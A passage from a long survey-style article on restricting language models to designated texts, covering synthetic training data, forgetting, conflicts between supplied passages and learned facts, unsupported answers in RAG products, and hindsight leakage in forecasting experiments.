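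Active Reading does nearly as well as supplying the text on the Wikipedia questions but far worse on finance, where many questions also need reasoning. In a version where the model was also told what kind of test it would face, the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on SimpleWikiQA after training on study text it wrote itself (66.3%) than on text written by a 70-billion-parameter model (62.3%). A developer who wants to keep a model to a fixed set of texts can therefore do without a more knowledgeable model to write the study text, but the smaller model could still add things it learned in its own pretraining.

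Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Mixed Training* that earlier methods, including EntiGraph and Active Reading, level off below RAG on Yang and colleagues' questions. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on both synthetic documents and synthetic questions and answers raised its score to 67.0%, a relative gain of 2.6% over RAG. A refined version beat RAG in five of six combinations of model and benchmark. Using the trained models with RAG worked better still, beating RAG alone by 9.1% on average. A 70-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic text, so outside knowledge could again enter the training data.

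### Forgetting

Further training makes a model forget, but it can damage general abilities without reliably removing facts, so it may not limit a model to one textbook. After O'Neill and colleagues taught their model twenty facts with varied examples, its score on a small test of mathematics, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81% to 62%.

The models often kept traces of facts they seemed to have forgotten. In the runs with repeated statements, the model at some point failed every question about many of the early facts. It still assigned statements of those facts a higher probability than before it learned them, and a median of 69% of the original increase remained. These facts came from fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining may behave differently, but a model's failure to answer is weak evidence that it has lost a fact.

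The standard remedy for lost ability is to mix some general text into the further training. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, tested this on twelve kinds of text, including legal documents and medical abstracts, with models of up to 1.27 billion parameters. They measured forgetting by the rise in the penalty on general web text, and fitted this formula:

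L = L₀ + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

L₀ is the penalty before further training, D is the number of unique tokens in the new texts, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of general text in the mix. The other letters are constants for each field. Forgetting therefore increases with the amount of new text and decreases with the size of the model.

For legal text, B is 263 and α is 0.78, so 1% of general text divides the middle term by (1 + 2.63)^0.78, or about 2.7. For medical abstracts, the same calculation gives about 4.2. Bethune and colleagues say that 1% "prevents" forgetting, but by their formula it greatly reduces forgetting without eliminating it. Adding the 1% had little effect on how well the models learned the new field.

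General text can even help a model learn the designated facts. When Lin and colleagues scaled up their training, they had to add a large share of general text before the model recovered its recall of the target documents. Doll and colleagues protected general ability by blending the weights of each specialised model with those of the original. Both methods also preserve outside knowledge, which is a drawback if the model must keep strictly to a fixed set of texts.

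### A direct test on historical texts

Fittschen, Li and colleagues tested how well each approach keeps a model to its texts in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025). They divided English books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into five periods between 1750 and 1940, and took 10 million training tokens from each period, about the size of the fifty textbooks. For each period, they trained a 345-million-parameter model from scratch, using a method developed for the BabyLM challenge, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the same text.

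The main test used example sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, each ending in or near a word whose meaning the dictionary dates. A model passed if the word was among its first 100 guesses. Stronger models can guess more words of any date, so Fittschen and colleagues corrected for this:

corrected leakage = (share passed for later meanings) / (share passed for earlier meanings)

The fine-tuned models leaked more, even after this correction. One sentence was about the police towing a car to a pound, a sense of "pound" first recorded in 1970. The Llama model fine-tuned on texts from 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" first, while the model trained from scratch on those texts did not include it in its 100 guesses.

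The models trained from scratch sometimes passed without a leak. The 1750–1820 model guessed "silver" in a sentence about winning three gold medals and a silver, where "gold" is a strong hint. It also completed the phrase "the end of the line", used in a sense that dates from 1948, although the phrase never appears in its training text.

Even a small amount of general pretraining can apparently increase leakage. Fittschen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small BabyLM model, and it too leaked more than the models trained from scratch. Llama has over twenty times as many parameters as those models, so its size could also contribute to the difference.

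The models trained from scratch had somewhat weaker general language ability. On a reduced version of BLiMP, the grammar test, they scored 70 to 74%, compared with 81 to 84% for the fine-tuned models and 82% for the original Llama. BLiMP's sentences are in modern English, which may put the models of earlier periods at a disadvantage.

Fittschen and colleagues say their approach guarantees the division between periods, but this depends on the books being dated correctly. They used Llama 3.3 70B to date the books, and on a test sample it was within ten years of the right date only 81% of the time. Their models also can't follow instructions, so a historian can use them to study how the meaning of "station" changed when the railways arrived, but can't ask them about it.

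## When the supplied text contradicts what the model learned

Further training on the designated texts leaves most of a general model's other knowledge in place, so the texts will sometimes contradict what the model learned earlier. For example, the astronomy textbook lists 14 moons for Neptune, but a recent model has probably learned that there are 16.

Researchers study this with a simple experiment. They ask a model a question without any text to find out what it believes, then ask again with a text that gives a different answer. The model can keep its own answer, adopt the one in the text, or give neither. Many papers summarise the results with the *memorization ratio*,

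M = k / (k + f),

where k is the number of times the model keeps its own answer and f is the number of times it follows the text. Answers that do neither don't count, so a low ratio doesn't always mean that the model usually followed the text.

### An early disagreement

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues made false texts by swapping names. For instance, they changed "declared war on Germany" to "declared war on Taiwan" in a passage on the First World War, then asked who the United States fought. A model that still answered "Germany" had ignored the passage.

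The main model was T5, fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage. Its memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions it had trained on and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training. For answers seen in training, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result with eight newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a false answer instead of editing a true passage. One passage describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites its royal palace as evidence. With two such passages in the input, the memorization ratio was only 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

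Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, sums up the disagreement by reporting that models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time in the first study and followed the text about 96% of the time in the second. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result with two false passages. The 47% is best treated as approximate because Longpre and colleagues' ratios vary so much with model size and the familiarity of the answer.

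Much of the difference comes from how the researchers made the false texts. Xie and colleagues also tried name-swapping, and the same models that had accepted their freshly written passages often kept their learned answers. Name-swapping leaves clues to the original answer in the rest of the passage. For example, one altered passage called London the capital of the USA but mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still gave the capital as Washington, D.C. Larger models kept their learned answers more often, perhaps because they are better at detecting such clues.

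Training also affects how much a model relies on memory. T5 learned from passages found by a search system. Some did not contain the answer, so training rewarded the model for answering from memory. It relied on memory more when Longpre and colleagues trained it on worse search results, and less when the passages always contained the answer. On questions whose answers had never appeared in training, the ratio was only 1.5%. But some reliance on memory is hard to remove. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, altered every passage their model received and still found a ratio of 2 to 15%.

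### When some passages agree with the model

A search often returns several passages, which may disagree. Xie and colleagues therefore mixed passages that supported a model's own answer with passages that contradicted it. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA, the quiz about people, places and works that KARLA's developers also used.

| Passages supplied | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
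| Two against the model's answer | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| One for, two against | 30.0 | 50.3 |
| One for, one against | 43.0 | 65.4 |
| Two for, one against | 86.2 | 91.0 |

A single supporting passage was enough for GPT-4 to keep its own answer half the time, even when two passages contradicted it. On the most popular subjects, with one supporting and one contradicting passage, it kept its answer about 80% of the time. The order of the passages also mattered for some models. Llama 2 7B kept its own answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when the contradicting passage came first, while GPT-4 hardly changed.

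If an assistant searches two editions of a textbook, and the old one lists 14 moons while the new one lists 16, the model may give the number it learned in pretraining. That answer will look grounded because one of the passages supports it.

### Five recent models and one false sentence

Jeripity Venkata repeated the basic experiment with five models and 450 questions from PopQA, in three equal groups according to how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The false text was a single sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (The director of this obscure film was Gus Trikonis.)

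In the simplest version, the model received the false sentence followed by the question. In another, the model first answered the question from memory, then received a message saying that a new source disagreed, giving the false sentence and repeating the question. In a third version, with 100 questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence, as a percentage of all its answers.

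| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | The same, best-known third | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 71.7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 71.0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 43.4 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 41 |

When the supplied sentence came alone, four of the five models followed it almost every time. They followed it less often after giving their own answer, and least often when the fact was well known. This fits the earlier finding that models retain frequently repeated facts best. Gemini was an exception and nearly always followed the sentence unless instructed not to.

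The model apparently sticks to an answer only if it gave that answer itself earlier in the conversation. When Jeripity Venkata told GPT-5.5 its previous answer in the same message as the false sentence, the model still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. A tutoring model that answers a student's first question from memory may therefore be harder to correct with the textbook later.

Instructions had the largest effect. Jeripity Venkata also told the models to answer the same 100 questions based only on the document, and they followed the document at least 91% of the time in every group of questions. He reports 100%, but that figure leaves out answers that matched neither name. Either figure is encouraging for someone who wants an assistant to stay with the designated texts.

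The scoring is crude, though. A program looked for the names in each answer and ignored words of fewer than six letters, so it could miss a short surname. It also couldn't tell whether a model gave a name as its answer or mentioned it only to reject it. When the models had to use their own knowledge, 34 of Claude's 100 answers and 49 of Gemini's matched neither the false name nor the learned one. DeepSeek's 53.4% is also partly due to the scoring, because another quarter of its answers in that version matched neither name.

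The questions may also make the models look more compliant than they are. Without any document, the models answered only 40 to 62% of them correctly, so the false sentence often replaced a wrong answer or a guess. When Jeripity Venkata told Llama its earlier answer, the model followed the false sentence 83% of the time if that answer was wrong and 57% if it was right. The other models showed no clear difference.

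### Plausible and implausible passages

Sun and colleagues used longer passages and found much more leakage. They built a separate test for each model, keeping only questions on which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected the alternative. Each question came with one of three kinds of passage:

- one that agrees with the model, for example that boulders caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars;
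- a plausible contradiction, for example that the gravity of Mars caused them;
- an implausible contradiction, for example that they come from an alien dance party.

The plausible passages came from existing collections of real disagreements between sources, and GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones.

The researchers then varied the task. In one version, the model had to answer only from the passage, and in another, only from its own knowledge. Both versions used multiple-choice questions with four options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, meaning those that match the source named in the instructions.

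| Task and model | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only: Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Passage only: Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Own knowledge only: Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Own knowledge only: Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Own knowledge only: GPT-5.2 | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |

On the passage-only task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned. Sun and colleagues call this the largest drop of any model, but their figures show a 46-point drop for Qwen2.5-14B. A clear instruction to use only the passage did not prevent either drop.

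GPT-5.2 also had trouble ignoring a passage. When it had to answer from its own knowledge, a plausible contradiction in the passage reduced its score from 89.2% to 33.7%, while an implausible one reduced it much less. So the same model can mix stored knowledge with the passage, whichever of the two it is supposed to answer from.

Contradictions did no such harm when the model only had to copy the sentence containing the answer. Qwen2.5-14B scored slightly higher on implausible passages (81 against 78 for word overlap). Models also followed a plausible contradiction more when it came with an explanation. The explanation raised Qwen2.5-14B's passage-only score from 70.2% to 85.5% and lowered its own-knowledge score from 25.7% to 4.1%. Repeating the passage improved passage-only scores about as much and did less harm when the model was supposed to ignore the passage.

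Some of the results look unreliable. OLMo2-13B scored 26% on the passage-only task, about the same as guessing, even when the passage agreed with what the model had learned, so it may have had trouble with the format. Mistral-7B scored 65% with agreeing passages and 29% with plausible contradictions in the main results, but the order reversed (45% and 58%) in a separate test of how forcefully to word the instruction. Sun and colleagues don't explain the reversal.

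### Why the two studies differ

Both Jeripity Venkata and Sun and colleagues told models to use only the supplied text, so the instruction can't explain why one found near-perfect compliance and the other a large drop. The texts are a more likely reason. "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" states the answer in almost the same words as the question, so the model needs to do little more than copy, and Sun and colleagues found that contradictions don't impair copying.

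The test passages can require judgement. One question asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. The model's answer from training is fishing. The passage meant to contradict it mentions that many residents work in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering, but doesn't identify the most common occupation. A model that answers "fishing" has used information from outside the passage, but a careful reader might not accept the official answer either.

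The 31-point drop also comes from implausible passages, while most of Jeripity Venkata's false answers were of the right type, such as another director. A few were absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul, and some of the cases where Llama did not follow the sentence were questions like these.

The choice of questions and the form of the answers probably matter too. Sun and colleagues kept only questions on which the model had a consistent belief, while Jeripity Venkata included many that the models couldn't answer. Multiple choice also lists the model's own answer among the options. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. Students' questions to a textbook assistant will often be closer to Sun and colleagues' questions, because students ask for explanations as well as names.

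### When following the text is the mistake

In one of Sun and colleagues' implausible passages, the advice for toothache is to polish away the decay with sandpaper and put motor oil on the tooth. An assistant that answers strictly from its documents would repeat this advice.

Two benchmarks from 2024 score such cases in opposite ways. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou altered documents on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, and counted it as a failure when a model gave up a correct answer for a false one in the document. Six leading models, including GPT-4o, did so more than 60% of the time, though less often when the false value was far from the truth. For part of *FaithEval*, Ming and colleagues also supplied passages with false claims, but they counted it as a failure when a model did not follow the passage.

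Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested this with fabricated medical evidence. They started from 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of clinical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and comes with reports of the trials. Throughout the question and the reports, they replaced the treatment with one of four things:

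- a made-up word;
- a real treatment for something else;
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball;
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin.

The trial results stayed the same. Nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, gave largely the same answers as for the real treatments. One calculated the results for patients in the "ladder" group of an HIV trial. Another suggested that "SIM card" might mean some flat, absorbable material. Models objected in a few answers, including one about the use of cocaine in HIV treatment. But up to 80% of responses about poisons gave no sign that anything was wrong.

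Telling the models to be sceptical helped only a little. Even then, each model's rate of choosing "uncertain" was, on average, less than 13 percentage points higher for the substitutes than for the real treatments. Using a second model to flag the problem didn't solve it either.

Some of these answers may not have been mistakes. The questions begin with words like "Given these studies", so a faithful answer gives whatever the studies report, even about a bowling ball. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that following the supplied text is usually desirable, but they object mainly that the models answered confidently without any warning.

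*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice medical questions that clearly call for the true answer. Each question was asked twice, first as written and then with one false sentence supporting a wrong option. Across 11 configurations of recent models, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and 51.5% of the answers that had been right became wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at high reasoning effort, scored highest on the original questions (83.5%) but lost 65% of its correct answers, while GPT-5.4, at medium effort, lost 36%.

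When Zhou and colleagues supplied a true sentence for the right option and false ones for all the others, average accuracy recovered to 70.5%. The models could often choose correctly between competing claims, but they were bad at rejecting a false claim presented alone. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the clinicians and other reviewers who checked a sample judged the official answer still correct after the addition in only 84% of cases.

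A false claim can mislead a model without much supporting evidence. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used part of the same benchmark to compare fabricated evidence with a bare assertion of the wrong answer. All three of their models adopted the wrong answer 10 to 27 points more often when it was simply asserted. Xie and colleagues' freshly written passages may have succeeded more because they lacked the contradictions that name-swapping leaves behind than because their details were convincing.

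### Obeying the text or weighing it

One position is that a model should follow the supplied text whenever its instructions say so, and that whoever chooses the texts is responsible for what they contain. This keeps answers traceable, and the owner can correct an error in the text itself. An assistant that overrules the text may be right about Neptune, but it may also overrule a new edition because its training data is out of date. Longpre and colleagues wanted models to rely on the passage partly because facts change after training.

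The other position is that a model should trust a text in proportion to its reliability, as a good doctor would. A little probability shows what this involves. Let p be the chance that the model's own answer is right and r the chance that the text's answer is right. If their errors are independent and exactly one of the two answers is right, the odds in favour of the text are

r(1 − p) : p(1 − r).

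Suppose the model is right with probability p = 90% on questions of this kind, and the text is right with probability r. When the two disagree, the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of the text if r is 99%, but 9 to 1 in favour of the model if r is 50%. The model should follow the text whenever r is greater than p.

But the model has to estimate both p and r. Models seem to take some account of p, since they hold on to well-known facts more firmly than obscure ones. Their estimates of r look much worse. In Zhou and colleagues' test, a false claim changed 18.5% of correct answers when it appeared as a patient's own belief, 65.2% when it was stated plainly, and 69.5% when it seemed to come from an official source such as a clinical guideline. A real guideline deserves more trust than a patient's belief, but anyone can make a false claim sound official.

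With a warning that the added text might be false, the share of correct answers lost fell by 10 to 14 points. Web search reduced that share much more for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hardest set of questions, from 81.5% to 16.1%, but an assistant restricted to its designated texts can't search the web.

The better position depends largely on who controls the texts. Strict obedience seems right when someone has deliberately chosen the texts, as with a syllabus or a historical archive. It is dangerous when the system retrieves pages that nobody has checked, especially if a reader might act on the answer. Weighing each text would be safer there, but it would also let the model replace the textbook's count of 14 moons with 16.

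A model could also follow the text but warn the reader about the disagreement, as in "The textbook lists 14 known moons, but this may be out of date." The warning brings in a little knowledge from outside the book, so a strict grounding test like Jacovi and colleagues' might fail the answer.

Current models don't do this reliably. Sun and colleagues gave models one passage that agreed with what the models had learned and one that plausibly contradicted it, and asked for every answer the passages supported. None of the five open models selected exactly the two right answers much more than 10% of the time. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7, while a model that always chose just one of the two right answers would score about 67.

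Linzmayer and Elhadad found that their models mentioned the misleading text in 81 to 98% of their written reasoning, but in only 7 to 90% of the answers a user would see. The models mentioned the bare assertions, which misled them most, less often than the fabricated evidence.

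## When the supplied text does not contain the answer

A 2022 astronomy textbook doesn't mention the moon of Uranus that the Webb telescope found in 2025. If a student asks about that moon, an assistant given only that textbook can decline to answer, use what it learned in pretraining, or make something up. Developers usually try to make it decline by adding an instruction such as "answer using only the provided facts".

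### What the instruction does

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested this instruction on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The 125 questions concerned entities in Wikidata, and the models received facts as triples, usually 50 at a time. Under the strict prompt, a model had to use only those facts and list the ones it had used. Under the permissive prompt, it could combine them with its own knowledge. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

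F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the model's answer.

| Facts in the input | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The right ones for the question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Those for an unrelated question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

(Canedo's summary attributes the 0.299 to the permissive prompt, but a later part of the paper explains that it comes from a third one, which told the models to answer to the best of their knowledge.)

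When the input contained no facts, the strict prompt reduced the score to about a ninth of what the models scored from memory. A reworded strict prompt reduced it further, to 0.019. The models had some of the answers in their weights but mostly did not give them, which is what the owner of a textbook assistant would want.

The permissive prompt allowed answers from memory. With unrelated facts in the input, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without help and 0.006 on those they couldn't, so nearly all of the overall score of 0.231 came from memory. Memory would help little with questions about a company's private records.

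A low F1 score doesn't prove that a model declined to answer, because a refusal and an invented answer both score zero. Canedo interprets the low scores under the strict prompt as refusals, which seems plausible, but measuring how often a model invents an answer requires a different kind of test.

### A retracted finding

Canedo retracted an early finding that supplying facts can make answers worse. In that analysis, the models with facts had the strict prompt, while the models without facts were free to use their memory. The models with facts scored 0.082 lower on questions that require a chain of three facts and 0.338 lower on questions that require four. With the strict prompt on both sides, the facts raised the score by 0.268 on three-fact questions and by 0.147 on four-fact questions, though there were only 12 four-fact questions and the gain on them could be due to chance.

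The mistake is easy to make, because an instruction to use the provided facts looks pointless when no facts are provided. Missing answers probably made the effect look larger. The harder questions all came from one benchmark, and only 16 of its 43 sets of facts contained the full answer. A model that kept to the facts, as instructed, was bound to do badly on the other 27.

When the right facts are present, the strict prompt appears to lower the score slightly, from 0.627 to 0.579 in the table, but Canedo warns against reading the result that way. The strict prompt required a line beginning with "Answer:", and the scoring program looked for that line. Under the permissive prompt the models often wrote ordinary prose, so the program needed a fallback method to find the answer. On the same answers, the strict prompt scored 0.045 lower than the permissive prompt with the fallback on and 0.039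 higher with it off. Both differences were statistically significant.

A fair test would ask for the same format under both prompts and check that the program reads both equally well. It would also test the restriction to the supplied facts separately from the demand for evidence, because asking for the evidence first lowered scores by 0.021 in another of Canedo's experiments. Until someone runs such a test, it is unclear whether a strict instruction makes an assistant worse at questions that its textbook does answer.

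### Three products and 18 missing answers

A study by do Rosario and colleagues measured how often commercial RAG products answer when they should decline. The researchers gave three products the same 1,000 web documents, one for each of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified. For 18 of the questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer, and the researchers kept these as a test. They asked every question three times, which gave 54 chances to answer without support.

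| Product | Underlying model | Answered without support | Of those, correct | Declined, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 | 11.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 | 3.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 | 0.2% |

Of the 74 unsupported answers, 45 were correct, and these count as correct in an ordinary accuracy score. Google's product had the highest accuracy over all 1,000 questions (96.8%) and CustomGPT.ai's had the lowest (86.6%), but all three products were right on 97 to 98% of the questions they answered.

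The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product has the lowest rate of unsupported answers. They disclose this and have published their logs. There were so few questions that the gap between 16.7% and 22.2% is only three questions against four, which is no real difference. Chance can't explain the gap between Google's 98.1% and the other two figures.

The prompts also differed. OpenAI's and Google's products received an instruction to rely on the documents and wording for declining to answer. CustomGPT.ai's product did not receive the wording for declining, because its platform doesn't accept an instruction with each request. This should have put the researchers' own product at a disadvantage, but it also means the comparison isn't purely between products. Google's product answered nearly everything even though its prompt included the wording for declining. It ran one of Google's smaller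 models with minimal reasoning, so a larger model might behave differently.

A system that often declines to answer can also decline when the documents contain the answer. CustomGPT.ai's product did this 289 times. In 258 of those cases its search had returned nothing, so the model had no evidence that the answer was in the collection. An assistant that failed this way could wrongly tell a student that the textbook doesn't cover Triton.

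An earlier study, *Sufficient Context* (2024), sorted questions by whether the supplied passages were enough to answer them. When the passages were not enough, every model tested often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, though the models still got a large share of these questions right. Even when the passages were enough, the models usually gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

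### When it pays to decline

Ordinary accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess can therefore only help. Do Rosario and colleagues, following a 2025 analysis by Kalai and others, give a correct answer +1, a wrong one −k and a refusal 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−k) = p − k(1 − p).

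Answering is at least as good as declining when this is zero or more. Rearranging gives p(1 + k) ≥ k, so the condition is

p ≥ k / (k + 1).

Do Rosario and colleagues chose k = 4, which makes the threshold 4/5, or 80%. If a model is 90% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5 points. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5, so the model should decline. With k = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with k = 9 it is 90%. Setting k to 0 gives ordinary accuracy, where answering never scores worse than declining.

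The choice of k depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A quiz app might use 1, while a lawyer who is held responsible for false citations might want a value much higher than 9.

The rule needs a change for an assistant tied to a textbook, because p is only the chance that the answer is true. A recent model may be 95% sure about the Webb moon, and the rule would then have it answer. That is why Do Rosario and colleagues gave −4 to every answer to the 18 questions, including the correct ones. Under that scoring, p becomes the chance that the answer is right and the documents support it. If the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that its textbook covers the moon, it can expect at most 0.1 − 4 × 0.9 = −3.5 points from answering, however sure it is about the moon.

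This change lowered the score of Google's product by 33 × 5 / 3,000 = 0.055 points per question, since each of its 33 correct but unsupported answers went from +1 to −4. Its final score was 0.793, behind OpenAI's 0.862 and slightly ahead of CustomGPT.ai's 0.767. With k = 9, Google's product fell to last place. OpenAI's product came first at all four values of k tested. None of the products had been told about the scoring, so the results measure their normal behavior rather than their ability to follow such a rule.

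### Finding facts and inventing them

When questions are about public facts, it is hard to tell leakage from invention. Do Rosario and colleagues suspect that a product that never declines to answer would make things up when used on private documents, where memory can't supply the right answer, but they didn't test this. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) used documents that no model could have stored knowledge about. Software filled a database with invented entities and facts, then used templates to turn it into documents. Some questions were about facts in the documents. Others were about entities that appear nowhere in them, or about details that a particular document lacks, so any specific answer to these was an invention.

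Roig tested 35 models with downloadable weights, processing 172 billion tokens in all. When given about 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model, GLM 4.5, invented answers to 1.2% of the trick questions, and the typical model invented answers to about a quarter. These are best-case figures, because Roig used the best temperature (how randomly a model chooses its words) for each model.

Two of the models were almost equally good at finding facts, so a test with only answerable questions would give them similar scores. GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.5% of the ordinary questions about single documents correctly, and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2%. But GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3.4% of the trick questions, while Llama 3.1 70B invented answers to 49.5%.

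Roig concludes that finding facts and refusing to invent them are distinct abilities. Some models that were good at the first were not good at the second. The abilities are still related, though. All seven models that invented answers less than 10% of the time were also good at finding facts, and the models that were worst at finding facts invented answers about 40% of the time or more.

Size doesn't explain the difference. The Llama 3.1 models invented answers 40% of the time at 8 billion parameters, 50% at 70 billion and 27% at 405 billion, while the GLM models mostly did much better. Roig suspects that some developers train their models not to invent answers. If so, the difference comes from post-training, which the owner of an assistant can influence only by choosing a different model.

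Longer inputs can also make models invent answers much more often. At 200,000 tokens, roughly the length of one of the 150,000-word textbooks imagined earlier, even the best of the 11 models tested invented answers to 10% of the trick questions. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 70% at 200,000. Putting the whole textbook into the input ensures that any answer in the book is included, but it may also make the assistant worse at noticing when the book has no answer.

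Searching for passages keeps the input short but may miss the right one. Canedo's results suggest that retrieving extra passages does little harm when the input is still fairly short. When he kept the facts needed for the answer and replaced the rest with unrelated ones, F1 changed by only 0.003. Going from 50 to 200 facts made no measurable difference either. But 200 short facts are only a few thousand tokens, so this doesn't conflict with Roig's results for much longer inputs.

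Roig's documents are simpler than real ones, and the study didn't include any GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Forecasts made with hindsight

When a model forecasts an event, the permitted texts can't contain the answer because the event hasn't happened yet. Researchers often test forecasting on past events, where they can check the result at once. They give the model information from before the event and tell it to ignore everything later. But a model trained on later text may already have the outcome in its weights.

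Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Llama 2 70B the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019. They asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020 and to consider only information up to the date of the call. The term "COVID-19", which didn't exist at the time, appeared in 6.8% of the answers, compared with 12.2% without the date instruction.

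Hindsight can also affect an answer less obviously. Sarkar and Vafa repeated the experiment with calls from 2018 and asked for the risks of 2019. Supply chains, pandemics or disease outbreaks came up in 19.7% of those answers, compared with 26.6% of the answers about 2020. A reader couldn't tell from a single answer about supply chains whether it was a good forecast or came from knowledge of later events.

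They also asked the model to pick the winners of elections to the US House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies. Even in races with a margin of 0.5 to 2%, which are usually considered unpredictable, it was right 70 to 80% of the time. They took the biographies from the website Ballotpedia after the elections, so some may have revealed the result. In that case the leak would be in the supplied text, not the model's weights.

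Hiding names and dates doesn't reliably stop a model from identifying the company and year. After Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from a sample of earnings calls, GPT-4 could still name the company in 70% of them, and in 61% after they also removed its products. Its guesses at the year of a call with no dates correlated at 0.79 with the actual year. Removing more would make identification harder, but it would also remove information needed to forecast an outcome rather than recall it.

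### Telling a model to forget

A broader test of such instructions is *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), which told three general models to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. It measured how often the instruction changed the answer in the right direction:

- For facts that had changed, such as who is president of the United States, the average success rate was about 82.5%.
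- For words that had gained a new meaning, such as "TikTok", it was about 70%.
- For events that depended on a later event, it was about 19%.

One question in the last group sets a cutoff of 2018 and asks what year the Tokyo Olympics took place. The right answer is 2020, because a model without knowledge of the pandemic would expect the Games on schedule. A model that answers 2021 is still using its knowledge of the pandemic, even though the question never mentions it. The low success rate for this group suggests that models can often set aside a later event when asked about it directly, but usually fail to work out what else would be different without it.

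Better prompts help models keep to a cutoff date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate their cutoff in one sentence and then recall relevant facts with their dates. They tested this on 900 historical events since the thirteenth century, asking whether each had ever occurred and setting the cutoff between zero and nine years before it. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 72.0% of the time with a plain instruction and 89.5% with the two extra steps.

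With a cutoff in place, the correct answer on that test is always "No", so a model that denied every event in history would score 100%. A useful instruction has to remove knowledge from after the cutoff and preserve knowledge from before it, but this test measures only the removal.

The success rates also vary a lot between studies. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the questions about dependent events in the original study and on 57% in the version by Asai and colleagues, who kept only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff. It isn't clear why that would raise the rate so much.

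The most direct comparison between pretended and real ignorance comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They took 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and tested nine models. The outcomes of 201 questions came before every model's stated knowledge cutoff, and the other 276 came after. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. A forecast's Brier score is

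B = (p − y)²,

where p is the probability the model gives and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the models' performance on the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage.

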